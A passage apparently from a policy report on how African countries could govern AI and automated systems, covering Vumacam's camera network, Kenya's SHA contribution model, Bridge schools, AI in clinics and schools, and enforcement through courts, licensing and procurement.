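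There seems to be no controlled study of Vumacam's network, though the 2020 dispute may have made one possible. When the roads agency suspended permit applications, it had approved 64 and 29 were still waiting. Its reasons for the suspension had little to do with crime in those streets. A researcher could compare hijackings and burglaries near the approved sites with those near the delayed ones. The pandemic lockdown distorted crime figures that year, but it affected both groups of streets.

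### Which duties would have changed what the operators did

The EU AI Act would have had little effect on Vumacam's main product. A number plate isn't biometric data, so neither the ban on live face recognition nor the high-risk entry for biometrics applies. The high-risk entry for policing does cover profiling, which can include analysing a person's movements, but only when a law enforcement body, or someone acting on its behalf, uses the system. Matching plates against a list of stolen cars would probably fall outside the high-risk tier. In Europe, the main limits on a plate-reading network come from data protection law.

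Kenya's bill would have covered Vumacam's network but would not have required anyone to read the company's assessment. The bill classifies whole sectors as high-risk, which is clumsy for clinics but covers a system that the EU's more careful list leaves out.

The most promising duty is already in POPIA. Section 57 requires an organisation to get the Information Regulator's authorisation before it processes, on behalf of others, information about criminal or objectionable conduct. Keeping watchlists of suspect cars for clients seems to fit that description, unless Vumacam is right that plates aren't personal information. Before authorising a watchlist, the Regulator could ask who may list a car, for how long, and how an innocent driver gets off the list. But if the Regulator misses its deadlines, the applicant may assume it has approval. This is a real danger because the Regulator expects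 to handle fewer cases on time. The duty also lapses in any sector where a code of conduct is in force, so the final code for gated communities needs to be at least as strict.

| What the operator does | Duty that would change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Security companies list any car they like | Prior authorisation, with rules for removing a car | Information Regulator |
| Officers search car movements without a court order | The same court order they need for phone records, which would take a new law | Courts, by rejecting the evidence |
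| A city uses crime cameras to catch illegal dumpers | POPIA's limit on reusing data for a new purpose | Information Regulator |
| Kenyan police run cameras with few data duties | An impact assessment before purchase, with no general exemption for the police | Kenya's High Court |
| Ethiopian police introduce AI kiosks | Human review of rejected or ignored complaints | Ethiopian Communications Authority, in theory |

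The Kenyan scenario is plausible. In 2021 the High Court halted the government's new digital identity card because officials had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. The police would cite security, which the identity card programme could not easily do, but a judge could still test that claim. South Africa's Information Regulator has also shown that it will confront the police. Its *Enforcement Notices* include one from May 2023 against the national police commissioner, after officers shared the personal details of rape victims on WhatsApp.

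For private companies, the Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority (PSiRA) may be a better enforcer than either. It licenses both Vumacam and its clients, so it knows their names and addresses, and a security firm cannot operate without its licence. PSiRA (2022) reported imposing R25.5 million in fines in 2021/22, more than twice the total of the Information Regulator's six known fines. The law would need only a few new licence conditions, such as requiring a case number for every search and a log that inspectors can copy.

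PSiRA is poorly placed to take on the work, however. In May, Parliament of South Africa (2026) reported that it had vacancies in its enforcement staff, a qualified audit and no governing council. *Murder, robberies and illegal firearms tarnish private security reputation* (Mabena, 2026) describes its difficulty in seeing risks beyond registration, after police seized 100 illegal firearms at a Soweto security company. Inspectors who miss illegal firearms are unlikely to notice a badly kept watchlist. But checking a search log is simpler than auditing an algorithm, and an inspector could do it on a visit that PSiRA already has to make.

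## AI in private health care and schools

Patients and parents usually choose a private clinic or school, whereas drivers in Johannesburg have no say in whether Vumacam's cameras record them. In principle, patients and parents can also leave a bad clinic or school, but poor families often have nowhere else to go.

### How much health care and schooling is private

The spending figures below are rounded from the World Health Organization's expenditure database for the early 2020s. The other figures come from household surveys and education statistics from different years, so they are only a rough guide.

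| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private share of health spending | About a third | About three-quarters | About 40% |
| Share that patients pay out of pocket | About a quarter | About three-quarters | About 6% |
| Use of private care | Roughly four in ten outpatient visits | Roughly 60% of care | About a quarter of households go to a private provider first |
| Primary pupils in private schools | About one in six | About one in five | About one in twenty |

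Private care means different things in the three countries. In Nigeria it includes thousands of small drug shops with no doctor. In South Africa it mostly means hospitals and doctors paid by medical schemes, private insurers that cover about one person in six. In Kenya, only about a quarter of people had any health cover by 2023 (allAfrica, *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms*, 2026), and most of the rest paid for their own care when they fell ill.

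Private schools' share of pupils is much higher in the cities than in the national figures. A 2010–11 census found that more than half of pupils in Lagos state attended private schools, and surveys from around then suggested that around six in ten did in Nairobi's informal settlements. Official statistics probably miss many such schools because the schools never registered.

### Software in clinics and insurers

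Penda Health, a private chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model inside the clinics' record system. It checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, which OpenAI helped to run, outside doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better.

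Nigeria's tuberculosis programme and its donor-funded partners use software from the Dutch company Delft Imaging to screen chest X-rays. Patients with high scores get a laboratory test, which catches most false alarms. A wrongly low score is more dangerous, because an infectious person may be sent home.

South African medical schemes use algorithms to look for fraud in doctors' claims. An inquiry for the schemes' regulator found in its final report, published in July 2025, that schemes had been about 1.4 times as likely to accuse black practitioners of fraud or waste as other practitioners, although it found no explicit racial bias in the algorithms.

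### How Kenya's health authority sets contributions

The state runs Kenya's most important health algorithm. The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the old national insurer in October 2024, and every Kenyan must register with it. Employers deduct 2.75% of salaried workers' gross pay. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) explains that for everyone else, the algorithm estimates household income from a questionnaire and SHA charges 2.75% of the estimate, with a minimum of KSh 300 (about $2.30) a month. More than four-fifths of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslip.

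SHA asks families about things like their roof, their toilet and whether they own a radio. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarises an investigation with the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The reporters obtained the list of 43 variables and the 2021 household survey SHA had used to train its model, and built their own copy of the model.

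The model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. It gives each answer a weight and adds the weights up to predict the logarithm of consumption per person. In tests by Lighthouse Reports, the model explained 66% of the variation among urban households and 46% among rural ones. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and got 16% right. It underestimated consumption for most of the richest.

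These errors follow from the mathematics. On average, a linear regression places a household only R² times as far from the mean as it really is:

average predicted distance from the mean = R² × true distance from the mean

With an R² of 0.46, a rural household that consumes a quarter of the typical amount is assessed, on average, as consuming just over half of it (0.25^0.46 ≈ 0.53), so it is charged about twice what it should pay unless the minimum applies. A household that consumes four times the typical amount is assessed, on average, as consuming less than twice the typical amount. Better data would raise R² and reduce the error, but no questionnaire would eliminate it.

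Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical family in Murang'a, north of Nairobi. The family earns KSh 11,000 a month, but the model predicts KSh 18,500, partly because they own a phone and finished secondary school. At a rate of 2.75%, they would pay KSh 509 a month instead of KSh 303.

SHA's designers knew that some households would pay too much and had to decide which ones. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government preferred to assess rich households correctly, because a rich household charged too little would never report it, while a poor household charged too much would appeal. This reasoning depends on appeals working, but when Florence Atieno, a pregnant woman in a poor part of Nairobi, used the automated appeal line, it rejected her request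 without giving a reason.

IDinsight, a consultancy hired by SHA, warned just before the launch that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too few of the poorest families and predated several economic shocks. IDinsight proposed changes that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. When Lighthouse Reports tested those changes, the share of low-income households placed in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%. SHA's staff and Safaricom, the phone company that also built the police camera network, were responsible for installing the new code, but neither has explained what they did. SHA described the older formula when it replied to Lighthouse Reports in November 2025.

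The copy may differ from the real system, because SHA did not release the weights and may have adjusted them later. Academics at three universities reviewed the work, and the copy fits about as well as a published model based on the same survey, so the general pattern is probably right even if the exact percentages are not.

SHA defends the tool as fairer than the old flat fee of KSh 500 a month, which took a larger share of a poor family's income than a rich one's. It also said that many countries use the same method, in a statement reported by Nairobi Leo. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports SHA's point that 92% of informal households were assessed at KSh 850 or less. But that figure doesn't show whether the poorest families are in the lowest band. By SHA's own numbers, more than half of these households now owe more than the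 old fee, and a charge of KSh 850 implies an income of about KSh 31,000 a month. Some households can surely afford the higher charge, but the community health worker who spoke to Africa Uncensored said that most of her clients, many of them below the poverty line, were charged KSh 650.

Only 4.78 million of SHA's 16.8 million principal members were active contributors in March 2026. If employers pay for nearly all of the 4.2 million salaried members, only about 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members, or one in twenty, are up to date. High assessments can't be the only reason so few pay, since irregular earnings make any monthly bill hard to pay. President William Ruto nevertheless cites the total number of registered people, 33.7 million, as evidence of better protection.

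A household that the model assesses wrongly may also miss out on a government subsidy. The government pays the contributions of the poorest families, and SHA uses the same kind of test to find them, according to a research brief by KEMRI-Wellcome, a health research programme in Kenya.

#### What an AI law would have changed

A lawyer in the EU could argue that SHA's tool isn't AI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI mention linear regression among the methods that can fall outside the definition, because they do little more than basic data processing. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court might read the definition more broadly for a system that millions depend on. The question doesn't arise under Kenya's bill, which explicitly includes automated decision-making.

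If the tool counts as AI, the EU Act would probably treat it as high-risk under two entries. The first covers access to public benefits and health care, and applies because SHA is a public authority. The second covers health insurance pricing by any insurer, although SHA could argue that an income-based contribution is closer to a tax than a price.

Under Kenya's bill, the tool would be high-risk once regulations existed, and SHA would have to assess its effect on human rights before launch. But IDinsight's report already contained much of what such an assessment would have found, and the government went ahead anyway. An AI Commissioner could have ordered a delay, but the President wanted the project finished quickly.

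A duty to publish the assessment would probably have achieved more. The IDinsight report was not public for about nineteen months, until the newsrooms obtained it. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that SHA disclosed the model's variables only after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to. Clause 28 of the bill would require SHA to tell people about the system's limits and what it does about bias but, in the text that Oraro reproduces, neither that clause nor the assessment duty in clause 26 requires the assessment to be public.

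### Bridge International Academies

Bridge opened in Kenya in 2009 as a chain of low-fee private schools. Its American parent company, NewGlobe, raised $13.5 million from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. According to IFC's *Management Report and Management Action Plan* (2025), the chain peaked in 2016 at 520 schools in four countries and had 106 left in Kenya by January 2025. Bridge has been a separate Kenyan foundation since 2024, and NewGlobe now mainly sells its teaching system to governments.

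At Bridge, a central team writes detailed lesson scripts and sends them to teachers' tablets. Head teachers follow another script when they observe classes and give feedback. This lets the company hire less qualified people. Just under a quarter of Bridge teachers had studied beyond secondary school, compared with three-quarters in other schools. Bridge teachers earned between a fifth and a third of a public teacher's pay and worked longer hours.

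#### The randomised evaluation

The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022). More than 25,000 children applied for 10,000 two-year scholarships awarded by lottery, so later differences between the winners and the other applicants could be attributed to the scholarship. Winning made children about a third more likely to attend Bridge, so the researchers scaled up the difference in test scores to estimate the effect of enrolling.

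Two years at Bridge raised primary pupils' scores by 0.81 standard deviations, equal to about 0.89 extra years of schooling. Pre-primary children gained 1.35 standard deviations, or 1.48 years. These effects are among the largest in international education research. Weaker pupils gained most, and the researchers found no sign that the gains came from rote learning.

The experiment tested the whole Bridge model, so it can't isolate the effect of the tablets. Bridge pupils also had longer school days and teachers who were absent less often. Most of the comparison children attended public schools, and the estimates comparing Bridge with other private schools are imprecise. Bridge pupils were more likely to report hazards on their playing fields. A World Bank fund, the Gates Foundation and Omidyar Network's education initiative helped pay for the study. IFC, Bill Gates and Omidyar had invested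 in Bridge, though none of the researchers took money from the company.

Civil society groups warned in *Civil society organisations highlight limitations of new study* (GI-ESCR, 2022) that others would use the study's results to justify for-profit schools and scripted teaching. That concern is about policy and doesn't undermine the estimates. The researchers wrote that their study was not a comprehensive evaluation of Bridge.

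#### Licences and complaints

The legal status of Bridge International Academies was in dispute for years. Kenya has looser registration rules for alternative schools, which often serve informal settlements. The education ministry decided that Bridge didn't qualify for these rules and should register its schools as ordinary private ones, according to GI-ESCR's *Ministry of Education in Kenya finds Bridge International Academies in breach*. In 2016, Uganda's government moved to close 63 Bridge schools over water and sanitation.

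In April 2018 a Kenyan human rights group complained on behalf of parents and teachers to IFC's watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The group alleged that most Bridge schools were unregistered, buildings were unsafe, working hours broke Kenyan law, and Bridge refused pupils with disabilities. CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report* (2023) concluded that IFC had underestimated the risks to children and had done too little about registration. IFC rejected the finding on registration, arguing that registration was a regulatory matter outside its environmental and social checks.

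During a visit in February 2020, community members told the investigators that two Bridge teachers had sexually abused at least 15 children. A second investigation found that IFC had known of 23 incidents of child sexual abuse during its investment. Eight years after the first complaint, IFC is still designing its remedy programme for survivors. CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026) rated the interim support for four former pupils "Not Effective".

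IFC and Bridge signed a confidentiality agreement in 2020, while CAO was investigating, and CAO says the agreement caused delay and extra cost. A law firm's review found no evidence that IFC had intentionally obstructed CAO, but the full review remains confidential, according to Devex's *Pressure mounts on IFC to release report on Bridge sexual abuse case*.

An AI law would have done almost nothing about these problems. In Bridge's lesson system, as the evaluation describes it, people write the scripts and a tablet displays them. The software doesn't infer anything, so it falls outside the EU's legal definition of AI and almost certainly outside Kenya's broader one. The serious harms came from adults, buildings and weak supervision, which are the responsibility of education inspectors and the police.

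### AI tutors and marking

Some private schools use AI to teach. Rising Academies, a school network in several West African countries, built a maths tutor called Rori that pupils use through WhatsApp. Owen Henkel and colleagues tested it in 2023 with about 1,000 pupils in Ghanaian schools. Some pupils used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week on top of normal lessons, and after eight months their maths scores had risen by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of the other pupils. The network makes the tool and uses it in its schools, so it would be both provider and deployer under the EU Act.

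Automated marking is less well documented. Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked Ghanaian pupils' short answers about as consistently as human experts, but this was a research exercise. Teachers in many private schools presumably use chatbots to mark work and plan lessons without telling anyone, and school registers would not show it.

The EU's education entry covers private schools as well as public ones, so it would include an AI essay marker in an unregistered school with sixty pupils. It would also include an adaptive tutor such as Rori, which uses pupils' results to steer their learning. But the entry refers to learning in educational institutions, so the same tutor on a parent's phone at home is probably outside it.

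### What the two laws catch and miss

| System | EU Act | Kenya's bill (once regulations exist) |
|---|---|---|
| SHA's contribution model | High-risk, if linear regression counts as AI | High-risk |
| Diagnosis support in a private clinic | High-risk if it needs a medical device certificate, as it probably would | High-risk |
| Software that sorts emergency patients | High-risk in any hospital | High-risk |
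| A private hospital's tool for choosing which non-emergency patients to admit | Usually not high-risk, unless the hospital acts for a public authority | High-risk |
| A medical scheme's fraud detector | Probably not high-risk | High-risk, as health care or finance |
| Adaptive tutor or essay marker in any school | High-risk | High-risk |
| The same tutor used only at home | Probably not high-risk | High-risk for its provider |
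| Bridge's scripted lessons | Not AI | Almost certainly not AI |

The biggest gap in the EU list for a country like Nigeria is private hospitals' use of AI to screen patients. Where patients pay three-quarters of the cost of care, the decision that keeps someone out of hospital is often made privately. A hospital might use software to predict which uninsured patients will pay their bills, then demand a large deposit from the rest. The EU entry on access to health services wouldn't apply, because no public authority is involved. The credit-scoring entry might, if a court accepted that the hospital was judging creditworthiness.

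Kenya's tier covers this hospital without any argument, although it also covers a school's timetable.

### Whether heavy duties would hurt the poor

Opponents of strict rules worry that clinics and schools serving poor families can't afford to comply. In *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute argues for proportionate rules and against copying other countries' laws, partly because regulators lack skilled staff. If the Bridge evaluation is right, a child who has to move to a public school because a Bridge school closes loses several months of learning for every year of attendance.

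However, AI duties apply to the software, so a school that can't afford to comply can stop using its essay marker and stay open. Its pupils would lose the benefit of the tool, which may be small. The loss may be large for a tool like AI Consult, because clinicians would make more wrong diagnoses without it.

The cost also depends on who has to do the assessment. At the illustrative €10,000 used earlier for assessing one system in Nairobi, a school with 200 pupils each paying €70 a year would spend more than two-thirds of its income on it. Spread over a chain of 106 schools, the same assessment would cost less than €100 a school, and spread over the 39,849 visits in the Penda study, about 25 cents a visit. The provider should therefore write one assessment for all its customers, as the EU Act mostly requires. Kenya's bill leaves it unclear whether the provider or the customer must do it, so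 a cautious school might pay for its own.

The case for strict duties is that these families are the least able to complain. The Bridge parents needed a human rights group to file their complaint, and waited more than five years for the findings. According to the complaint, Bridge had also sued three of its critics. Parents can change schools, which gives a private school some reason to behave, but only over things they can see, such as fees and broken toilets. They can't see whether a marking program gives lower scores to pupils who write in Kenyan English.

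Problems with complaints justify imposing duties, while cost mostly affects who should bear them. A small school or clinic could, at very little expense, tell people that it uses AI, name someone who can overrule it and keep the AI's results in case of a dispute.

The case for treating SHA more lightly is much weaker. Its members can't switch to another public insurer, it can spread the cost over nearly 17 million principal members, and a wrong estimate can keep a sick person away from hospital.

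## Enforcing the rules without a strong AI regulator

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) disclosed what its contribution model measures only because the country's Ombudsman ordered it to. Several other existing bodies have stronger powers than the Ombudsman, and they can use them before a country has an AI law. Judges can halt a project, a medical council can withdraw a firm's licence, and a ministry or a foreign bank can refuse to buy a system.

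| Who can act (Kenya) | What triggers it | What it can order | What it costs the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court | A petition, including one brought in the public interest | Stop a system, cancel a decision, delete data, pay damages | Lawyers, and a year or two of waiting for a final ruling |
| Licensing bodies | A complaint, an inspection or a licence renewal | Suspend or cancel the licence | Very little, but the complainant doesn't control the case |
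| Public buyers | A tender or a breach of contract | Withhold payment or end the contract | Only a bidder can challenge a tender, and must pay fees and lawyers |
| Foreign customers and investors | A contract clause, an audit or a complaint to a lender's watchdog | Demand documents or take their money elsewhere | A complaint to a watchdog is free but can take years |

### Digital identity in the Kenyan courts

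Kenya's government began collecting biometric and other personal data for a national identity database in March 2019, before the country had a data protection law. Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID* recounts what followed. In January 2020 the High Court barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates and let the project continue on condition that the government first put a proper legal framework in place. The government published two sets of regulations that October. In November the interior ministry announced a new identity card, the Huduma Card, without assessing its effect on people's data. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that brings constitutional cases, sued within a week.

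In October 2021, nearly eleven months later, the court cancelled the rollout and ordered an impact assessment before the ministry went any further. The ministry obeyed, but it had not published the assessment when the Forum reviewed the case. By the time of the ruling, the government had distributed millions of cards, according to CYRILLA's *R v. Joe Mucheru and 2 others*, a summary in a database of digital rights cases.

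The government then replaced the card with another, the Maisha Namba, and the litigation started again. When a judge lifted one injunction in February 2024, 600,000 applications for new or replacement cards were waiting, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. In July another judge paused the scheme because the damage would be hard to undo if the court later found it unconstitutional (Biometric Update, *Kenyan High Court pauses national digital ID for third time*). The court set that pause aside later in 2024. Each pause protected people's data but left some of them without an identity card, which Kenyans need for most dealings with the state.

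Judges can also correct the results of bad data. In January 2025 the High Court in Garissa ordered the government to issue nationality documents to Kenyans whom official records wrongly listed as refugees. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the error had kept people out of schools and jobs.

In Kenya, a campaign group can reach a judge more easily than the people affected can. Someone whose own data is at stake must normally complain to the Data Commissioner first, but an organisation doesn't have to, because only a "data subject" can complain. In the Huduma case, the court therefore turned away Yash Pal Ghai, a legal scholar who had sued as an individual, and heard Katiba Institute on the same facts. In May 2025 the court struck out another petition because the people bringing it had skipped the other remedies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court of Kenya issued ruling in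 Ndung'u and another v Wachira*. A patient harmed by a clinic's software might do best to find an organisation willing to sue. Kenya has several, but many African countries have few.

### Worldcoin

The Worldcoin case tested the same court against a foreign company. The project, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give them a digital identity. In 2023 it offered Kenyans crypto tokens worth about KSh 8,200 for a scan, and large crowds queued at a Nairobi conference centre (Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*).

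The Data Commissioner's office told the company in June 2022 to restrict its data processing, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). In September the company's lawyers replied by email that it would carry on. The authorities suspended the project in 2023, after the crowds had formed. Katiba Institute and four other organisations then went to court.

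Justice Roselyne Aburili gave judgment in May 2025, more than twenty months after the organisations applied. She found that the company had not carried out a proper impact assessment, and that consent obtained with crypto tokens was not freely given. She prohibited further collection on those terms and ordered the company to erase the data within seven days, under the Data Commissioner's supervision. She ordered each side to pay its own costs because the case was of great public interest.

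The company deleted the data, but the date is unclear. Kagonye reports that the Commissioner told MPs in May 2025 that her office was dealing with the company about the deletion. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the public notice confirming the deletion is dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment. Katiba Institute, which had good reason to protest if it doubted the notice, praised the regulator for ensuring full compliance.

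The case doesn't show that courts can replace a regulator. The judge said the regulator's detailed account and evidence had persuaded her. The organisations therefore won partly because the regulator had questioned the company in writing from April to September 2022 and could show the court the correspondence. The foreign companies were also easy to bring to court, because they had agents in Kenya and their Nairobi lawyers had taken part in the case for months before objecting to how the companies had received the papers. A firm that offers an app from California and has no Kenyan agent would be harder to reach. The judge also refused to order the government to issue guidelines on the commercial use of data, because she accepted that it was already working on the problem.

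### The February 2026 order on high-risk AI

iAfrica links Kenya's AI bill to a High Court order of 6 February 2026, made in response to a petition about high-risk AI. A reader might assume that the court restricted such systems, but it declined to. Nairobi Leo dates the ruling to 5 February.

Three activists asked the court in Kerugoya, a town in central Kenya, to stop the government from deploying or authorising "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" until it decided their case. Justice Edward Muriithi agreed that the matter was urgent, but he refused the temporary ban because it was too broad to grant before hearing from the government (Walter, 2026, *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*). He set a hearing for 19 February, and the press doesn't seem to have reported what happened there.

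Kenyan judges act much faster against a single named system. In March 2026 the High Court suspended a new scheme that fined motorists automatically, two days after a petition argued that it punished people without a hearing, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*. In December 2025 judges halted the sharing of sensitive health data under a health agreement with the United States, then suspended the whole agreement, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025). When a trade union challenged compulsory facial biometrics the month before, the other side's lawyer didn't oppose the application and said that her client was already doing an impact assessment, according to the ruling published by Kenya Law.

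These orders were temporary, and the systems may return. But the orders suggest that in Kenya, a petition against one AI system that skipped a specific legal step has a good chance of stopping it within days, while a petition against risky AI in general does not.

### Licences for clinics, lenders, schools and guards

A licensing body can make a simpler threat than a fine, because a business that loses its licence has to stop operating. A recent example is Rology, which sent scans from Kenyan hospitals to radiologists through an AI-assisted platform. It said it had served more than 60,000 patients and supported 40 public health facilities.

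Officials of the Kenya Association of Radiologists sued, alleging that the company Rology exported images without patients' consent and disclaimed responsibility for the accuracy of its reports. In June 2026 the High Court suspended Rology until it complied with the data protection and digital health laws (Gitonga, 2026, *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures*). The judge also ordered the health ministry and the medical council, which licenses doctors and clinics, to cancel the company's approvals for handling patient records. The council and Rology had to pay the costs of the case.

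The medical council could presumably have acted without a lawsuit. The court found that state regulators had failed to ensure that Rology met the licensing and data protection rules, according to Mwanaspoti's *Court freezes AI-powered radiology platform over patient safety, privacy fears*. Soon after the ruling, two medical associations warned hospitals and clinics that radiology reporting must stay within the regulatory framework, as Radio Generation reported in *Hospitals warned as medical bodies tighten rules on radiology reporting* (2026). Any hospital with a similar supplier now had a reason to check its contract, even without an inspector's visit.

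Local radiologists compete with Rology for work, so the petition served their own interests as well as their patients'. Rology argued that licensed Kenyan radiologists reviewed every report and that it eased a shortage of specialists. A remote hospital that lost the service may have had nobody else to read its scans. TechTrendsKE's *Rology's Suspension Brings Kenya's Health-Tech Oversight Into Focus* (2026) calls the ruling an early test of how Kenya will regulate digital health care, but the orders concern registration and data handling and don't settle whether the AI read scans well.

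Licensing reaches further in lending, where an app store helps enforce it. Since 2022, digital lenders in Kenya have needed a licence from the central bank, which had approved 126 of more than 700 applicants by mid-2025. Google requires loan apps in its Kenyan store to show that they have a licence or have applied for one, so a lender that has done neither can lose its customers even if no official inspects it. The central bank could also use licensing to regulate AI in lending, by requiring lenders to explain refusals and report approval rates for men and women.

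Licensing works less well for schools. Closing a school harms its pupils, so parents and politicians resist. Uganda's High Court backed the government's closure of the Bridge schools in November 2016, yet some were still teaching more than a year later. An education ministry's threat would be more believable if it could order a school to switch off a marking program without closing the school.

Security companies also need a licence, from PSiRA in South Africa and a similar authority in Kenya, so either body could attach conditions on how they use cameras.

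The main gap is businesses that have no licence to lose, such as unregistered schools, informal clinics and firms that sell hiring software, which no Kenyan body licenses.

### Conditions in public contracts

A government that buys an AI system can write its own rules into the contract. It can ask for error rates for different groups, a published impact assessment, logs that an auditor can read, and the right to end the contract and take its data. If the supplier breaks the terms, the government can stop paying, which is much easier than prosecuting. A group of EU experts has drafted model clauses for public buyers of AI, and a Kenyan ministry could adapt them for almost nothing.

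The method can also change how a supplier treats its other clients. Gauteng pays for access to thousands of Vumacam's cameras, so the province could insist that the company check every watchlist on its platform, including those that private guards load. Vumacam would have to either apply better rules to all its clients or lose a very large one.

However, outsiders have little power over procurement. In Kenya, a losing bidder has 14 days to ask the Public Procurement Administrative Review Board to review a tender. The Board must decide within 21 days and can cancel an award. The people whom the AI system will score or film can't apply to the Board.

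A losing bidder can get a government contract declared invalid without winning the work or ending the state's dependence on the supplier. This happened in South Africa, where the government hired Cash Paymaster Services in 2012 to pay social grants to millions of people. A losing bidder, AllPay, went to court, partly because a late notice had changed the requirements for checking recipients' biometrics. The Constitutional Court declared the contract invalid in 2013 but let Cash Paymaster Services continue so that recipients would still get their money. When the contract was due to end in 2017, the state still had no replacement, and the court had to extend it. Other judges later ordered the company to repay R316 million, and it went into liquidation in 2020.

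Contract terms also work only if the buyer wants to use them. SHA's consultants warned it before launch, and it went ahead anyway. The terms don't bind a school or security guard company that the state doesn't pay.

### Foreign customers and investors

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how European rules reach African companies through business dealings. It examines banks, financial technology firms and other technology companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Okoro and Radeljić read the Act alongside each country's laws, policies and official guidance, then applied the same business scenarios to all four. They chose the countries for their differences and don't present them as typical of Africa.

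They distinguish four kinds of exposure to the Act:

| Exposure | How it arises | Who applies the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct legal | The company sells an AI system in the EU, or someone there uses its output | European authorities |
| Contractual | A European client or parent company writes duties into an agreement | The client or parent company |
| Market access | A company can't win or keep European business without evidence of how it manages AI | Customers, by buying elsewhere |
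| Supervisory or reputational | Investors, customers or regulators worry about the company's AI, even if the Act may not apply | Investors and local regulators |

A Nigerian company that calculates credit scores in Lagos could fall under the EU AI Act if a lender in Europe uses them. A Nairobi bank that buys a European system and uses it only on Kenyans normally isn't covered, although the seller may pass on documents and conditions. An African company that labels data for a European maker of high-risk systems isn't automatically a provider under the Act, but the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs.

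Okoro and Radeljić draw four conclusions. Data protection, banking and cybersecurity rules in all four countries give companies a useful start but don't determine whether they are providers or deployers, or which risk tier a system belongs in. Companies need evidence about their AI systems as much as they need policies, because even a well-run bank may know little about a model it rents. European clients may ask for more than the Act requires, so suppliers should negotiate rather than treat every request as law. Every company should meet a basic standard, such as keeping a list of its AI systems and naming someone responsible for them, with stricter checks for riskier uses.

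The study treats the high-risk duties as having started in August 2026, but the omnibus postponed those for sensitive uses such as credit scoring until December 2027. The Lagos company therefore has another year before the direct duties apply, although a European client may want the paperwork sooner. The study is also desk research, with no interviews or actual contracts, so it can't show how often African companies receive such demands.

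The larger limitation is that a German bank auditing its Nairobi supplier is protecting itself and German borrowers. If the supplier runs the same software for a Kenyan lender, Kenyans may benefit incidentally, but they can't enforce the German bank's contract. Small suppliers may lose the business altogether, because a start-up that builds on someone else's model often can't get the information the client wants.

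Investors can investigate the harm itself, and people affected by some of their projects can complain to them for free. One example is the International Finance Corporation's investment in Bridge International Academies, but the watchdog that investigated it could not order anyone to pay compensation.

### Proposals for reform

The proposals below differ in how many officials they need. For a rough comparison, suppose a country has 2,000 high-risk systems and a reviewer can check 25 a year, as in the earlier estimate. Reading every assessment would take 80 reviewers, while reading a random 5% would take four.

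#### Copy the law now

Supporters of copying can point to Kenya's Huduma and Worldcoin rulings. Both relied on section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which closely follows the GDPR and requires an impact assessment for risky uses of data. In the 2021 Huduma ruling, the court enforced that section before the regulations explaining it were in force, when the Data Commissioner had been in office for less than a year. In the 2025 Worldcoin ruling, the judge used it against a company that had openly defied the regulator, and she also drew on European court rulings. Supporters can argue that judges could likewise use a copied AI law from its first day, even with the Commissioner's post vacant.

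This is good evidence for copying short duties that a judge can apply unaided. It offers little support for Kenya's AI bill, which leaves the contents of the risk tiers to a minister, so a judge would have had nothing definite to enforce. European rulings also need careful handling. The High Court of Kenya cited the EU's *Google Spain* judgment to support the need for specific consent, though that case is mainly about people's right to have search results removed.

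The export argument is weaker. A Nairobi company that sells to a European bank has to follow the EU's rules whatever Kenyan law requires, and a slightly different Kenyan version could mean doing the paperwork twice.

In allAfrica, Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to ask first how companies and public agencies already use AI, who controls the data, who suffers when a system fails and whose interests nobody protects. A ministry could do much of this with a survey and a few staff, and the answers would help it write a better list of high-risk uses.

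#### Put AI rules into data protection law

Angola is revising its 2011 data protection law to cover automated decisions, credit scoring and the transparency of algorithms. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* reports that the revised law would let people refuse to have important decisions made by software alone. Companies would have to explain the logic behind decisions, and people could challenge the results. These rights are closer to those in the GDPR than to the EU AI Act, to which TechCabal compares them, so Angola is still borrowing from Europe.

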